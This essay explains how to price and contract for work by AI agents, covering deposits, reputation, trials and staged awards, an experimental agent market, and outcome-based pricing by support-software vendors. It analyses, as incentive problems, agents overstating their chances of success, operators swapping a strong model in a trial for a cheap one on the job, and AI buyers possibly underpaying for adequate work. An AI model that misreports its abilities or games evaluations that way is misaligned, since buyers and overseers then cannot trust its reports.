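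A buyer that accepts a bid of 102 for a task worth 100 would still gain 15 on average, because it would collect the deposit 40 percent of the time. A buyer that requires deposits therefore shouldn't reject bids on price alone. The overconfident agent's bid would earn the buyer even more, but the buyer would still not get the finished work in 40 percent of cases. If it needs the work by a deadline, a deposit of 40 may not cover the damage.

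The penalty gives the operator a reason to measure its agent's record and correct the agent's claims before bidding. Doing so takes time and many completed jobs, and the penalty works only if the operator bears the losses.

Suppose the contract sets a penalty of 40 for failure but the operator can pay only 10. The buyer's average gain falls from 40 to 28. The operator's incentives may be even worse if it buys computing power on credit and can't repay after a failure. It keeps 15 when it succeeds and loses nothing of its own when it fails, so it would accept a job with almost no chance of success. The computing supplier would bear most of the cost.

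Taking the deposit in advance solves this problem, but it excludes operators with little cash, even if their estimates are accurate. A buyer could accept insurance instead. The insurer would have a reason to examine the operator's record before offering cover.

### Reputation and paid trials

If an operator wants more work, a bad reputation can hurt it even when it has no deposit to lose. With payment per attempt, the exaggerated claim in the example earns the operator 15 and leads to failure 40 percent of the time. Exaggeration is therefore unprofitable only if each failure costs the operator at least 37.5 in future profit, or two and a half jobs.

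Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. They recommend credentials for specific skills instead of one overall score, and limits on transaction size for agents that have not yet earned trust. A record comparing an agent's stated chances of success with its results would also help, because it would distinguish an agent that honestly took on hard work from one that claimed the work was easy.

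Choosing by reputation can produce its own winner's curse. Suppose 50 agents have each done 20 jobs, and each has a 75 percent chance of succeeding at any job. The best record will average about 94 percent, but the agent that holds it will succeed on only 75 percent of its next jobs, on average. One operator could exploit this by running all 50 agents under different names and advertising the one with the best record.

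A paid trial gives the buyer fresh evidence. In a trial of five small tasks, an agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each task passes all five 59 percent of the time, while an agent with a 60 percent chance does so only 8 percent of the time. But if twenty of the weaker agents enter, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one passes all five. The buyer should therefore limit the trial to a few finalists or make it longer.

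An operator can also try harder in the trial than on the job. In Liu and colleagues' experimental market, the contractor chooses which model does the work and how much reasoning it uses. The same freedom would let an operator pass a trial with a strong model and do the job with a cheap one. The contract should require the same model and settings for both, or let the buyer test the finished work as strictly as the trial work.

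### Staged awards and scoring auctions

The buyer can award the job in stages instead of running a separate trial. Suppose the first stage costs the operator 15 and shows for certain whether the attempt will succeed. The buyer pays 20 for that stage and, if the result is good, another 40 for the rest. If the real chance of success is 60 percent, the buyer gains 16 on average, compared with nothing when it pays 60 for the whole attempt. Stopping early also avoids wasted work.

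Most first stages are less informative than this. The hard part of a job may come last, and an agent may do good early work on a plan that was never going to succeed. Replacing an agent halfway through may also be expensive for the buyer, which lets the operator ask for more money, as construction contractors sometimes do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in the contract to take over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint.

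A buyer that cares about quality as well as price can hold a scoring auction, in which a published formula combines the two into one score. In 1993, the economist Yeon-Koo Che analyzed one version in which the winner must deliver exactly the price and quality it offered, and another in which it only has to match the score of the best losing bid. Che showed that both versions give the buyer the same average benefit if the formula reflects the buyer's real preferences. The buyer can do better with a formula that rewards quality less than the buyer values it, because this leaves less profit for the firms with the lowest costs.

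In Che's model, each firm knows its own costs, and the buyer can hold the winner to the quality it promised. But an agent's stated chance of success may be wrong, and the buyer can't enforce it on a single task, because even an honest agent with a 90 percent chance sometimes fails. If the formula rewards a high stated chance, it selects the agents that overstate the most.

A contract for many similar tasks makes an agent's claim easier to enforce. Suppose an agent promises nine successes in ten independent tasks. If its real chance of success on each task is 60 percent, it keeps the promise only 5 percent of the time. But an agent whose real chance is 90 percent also breaks the promise 26 percent of the time. The penalty should therefore grow with the shortfall, so that an honest agent with slightly bad luck loses little.

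### A market in which the buyer judges the work

All of these contracts depend on someone judging whether the agent succeeded. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI buyers do this in *Diagon*, their experimental market of 25 agents, five from each of five small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The five agents from each model had different specialties, such as coding or data science. The agents traded work from a pool of 234 tasks over 24 rounds. Every six rounds, the researchers removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. They repeated the experiment ten times.

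Contractors were guaranteed half the amount they bid, and buyers had to decide whether to pay the rest without seeing the work's true score. Each contract covered ten units of similar work, because on single tasks the agents' deliberations over bidding, judging and paying used up the gains from trade. Elaborate remedies would also use up the gains on small jobs.

For comparison, each agent did its own assigned tasks without trading. The market produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task, where surplus is the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the computing cost. Quality was also higher. The gains probably reflect better matching of tasks to specialists, because an agent working alone had to do whatever it received. They don't show that the payment rule worked well, since the experiment changed both who did the work and how they were paid.

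The buyers could recognize excellent work and obvious failures, but they judged middling work poorly. Among tasks that scored between 0 and 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, so quality accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in payment. Contractors therefore had little reason to improve partly successful work.

Buyers also underpaid for 14 percent of adequate work. Liu and colleagues count work as adequate if it scores at least 0.5, and as underpaid if the payment is below 95 percent of the bid. The guarantee limited this loss to about 7 percent of income for a contractor whose work was all adequate and whose bids were all the same size.

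These underpayments may have been honest mistakes or attempts to save money, since the buyer kept whatever it didn't pay. Having a third party with no stake in the payment settle it could help separate the two explanations. *Diagon* can run such markets, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing this. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the problem.

Buyers that paid a larger share of their bids also tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a bad reputation hurt unfair buyers. It could also mean that richer agents could afford to pay in full, or that some models were better at both trading and judging.

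Two other rule changes had drawbacks. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, they traded much less with other families, and the work didn't improve. When the researchers removed agents six times as fast, quality and wealth fell sharply. Agents that don't expect to last have less reason to protect their reputation, but this test can't show that this caused the fall.

An overly lenient judge turns payment on success back into payment per attempt. In the earlier example, the operator loses 9 on average if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge accepts 37.5 percent of failed attempts as successes, the operator breaks even and the buyer's gain falls from 24 to 15. If it accepts every failure, the buyer gains nothing and the operator makes 15. A judge that rejects good work has the opposite effect, and honest operators will raise their prices to cover the risk.

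### How AI companies charge in 2026

Payment by outcome is spreading, though most sellers don't use it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged this way, up from 18 percent six months earlier. OpenAI now lets some major customers pay by outcome for tasks such as customer support, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that corporate IT teams would pay more attention to outcome-based pricing within 12 months. Salesforce offers pricing by credit, conversation, user and resolution for its agents, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift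 AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

Customer service has the clearest prices. In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr puts the price of a resolved conversation at $0.99 from Intercom, $0.50 from HubSpot, and $1.50 or $2.00 from Zendesk, depending on whether the buyer commits to a volume in advance.

A seller that charges this way bears the cost of failed attempts, and it may lose money even on successful ones. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Intercom knew about the loss when it set the price, so this was not a winner's curse, and its margins later recovered.

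Commitments can move the risk back to the buyer. Suppose a Zendesk customer commits to 1,000 resolutions at $1.50 each because a demonstration went well, and unused resolutions don't carry over. If the agent resolves fewer than 750 conversations, paying $2.00 for each without a commitment would have been cheaper. Intercom's base plan for its agent, Fin, costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions. A customer whose agent resolves only five still pays $49, or $9.80 per resolution.

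### Who decides that a problem is solved?

The sellers' prices aren't directly comparable, because each seller defines success differently. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore costs the business $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but not everyone who gives up comes back.

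Zendesk counts a request as resolved only if there have been 72 hours of inactivity and the bot's answer has passed an AI evaluation. For agents that answer support tickets, Zendesk uses its own language model to check whether the request was resolved. This should exclude some failures that would be counted as resolved under a rule based only on inactivity. But Zendesk both bills the customer and runs the evaluation, and its model may make the same mistakes as the agent it is evaluating.

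The definition of a billable outcome can also change. Since March 2026, Intercom has charged for some conversations that end with a handoff to a person, if the business set up the procedure to end that way. This may be fair, because an agent that identifies the customer and finds the order saves the employee time. But a buyer can no longer assume that every paid outcome is a problem solved without staff.

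Customers disputed Zendesk's counts early on, in the replies to Shawna11's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a post on the company's customer forum. One wrote that in about 60 percent of their "automated resolutions" the person had simply left the conversation. Another expected a bill for 2,100 resolutions, although only 401 people had confirmed that the answer solved their problem. Zendesk staff acknowledged that the system had counted some conversations as resolved when the bot didn't understand the request, and said they had released a fix.

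These complaints came from a trial period more than two years ago, and unhappy customers are more likely to post. Some customers who leave without replying are satisfied, so the 401 confirmations probably undercount the problems the bot solved. But neither the buyer nor the seller could tell from silence alone how many it had solved.

Durr advises buyers to get the definition in writing, including how it treats silence, and to ask what share of their conversations the seller will commit to resolving. Such a commitment makes the seller's forecast binding. Buyers should also test the definition on real cases, including one that the AI hands to a person halfway through.

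In May 2026, Zendesk began showing customers which tickets it had counted as resolved (Zendesk, 2026). A buyer can read a random sample of them and estimate how many really were. If 70 of 100 sampled tickets were resolved, the true share is probably between 61 and 79 percent. The buyer can then compare sellers by the price of a real resolution. A seller that charges $0.50 per ticket but resolves only 40 percent of the tickets it bills for costs $1.25 per real resolution, while one that charges $0.99 and resolves 90 percent costs $1.10.
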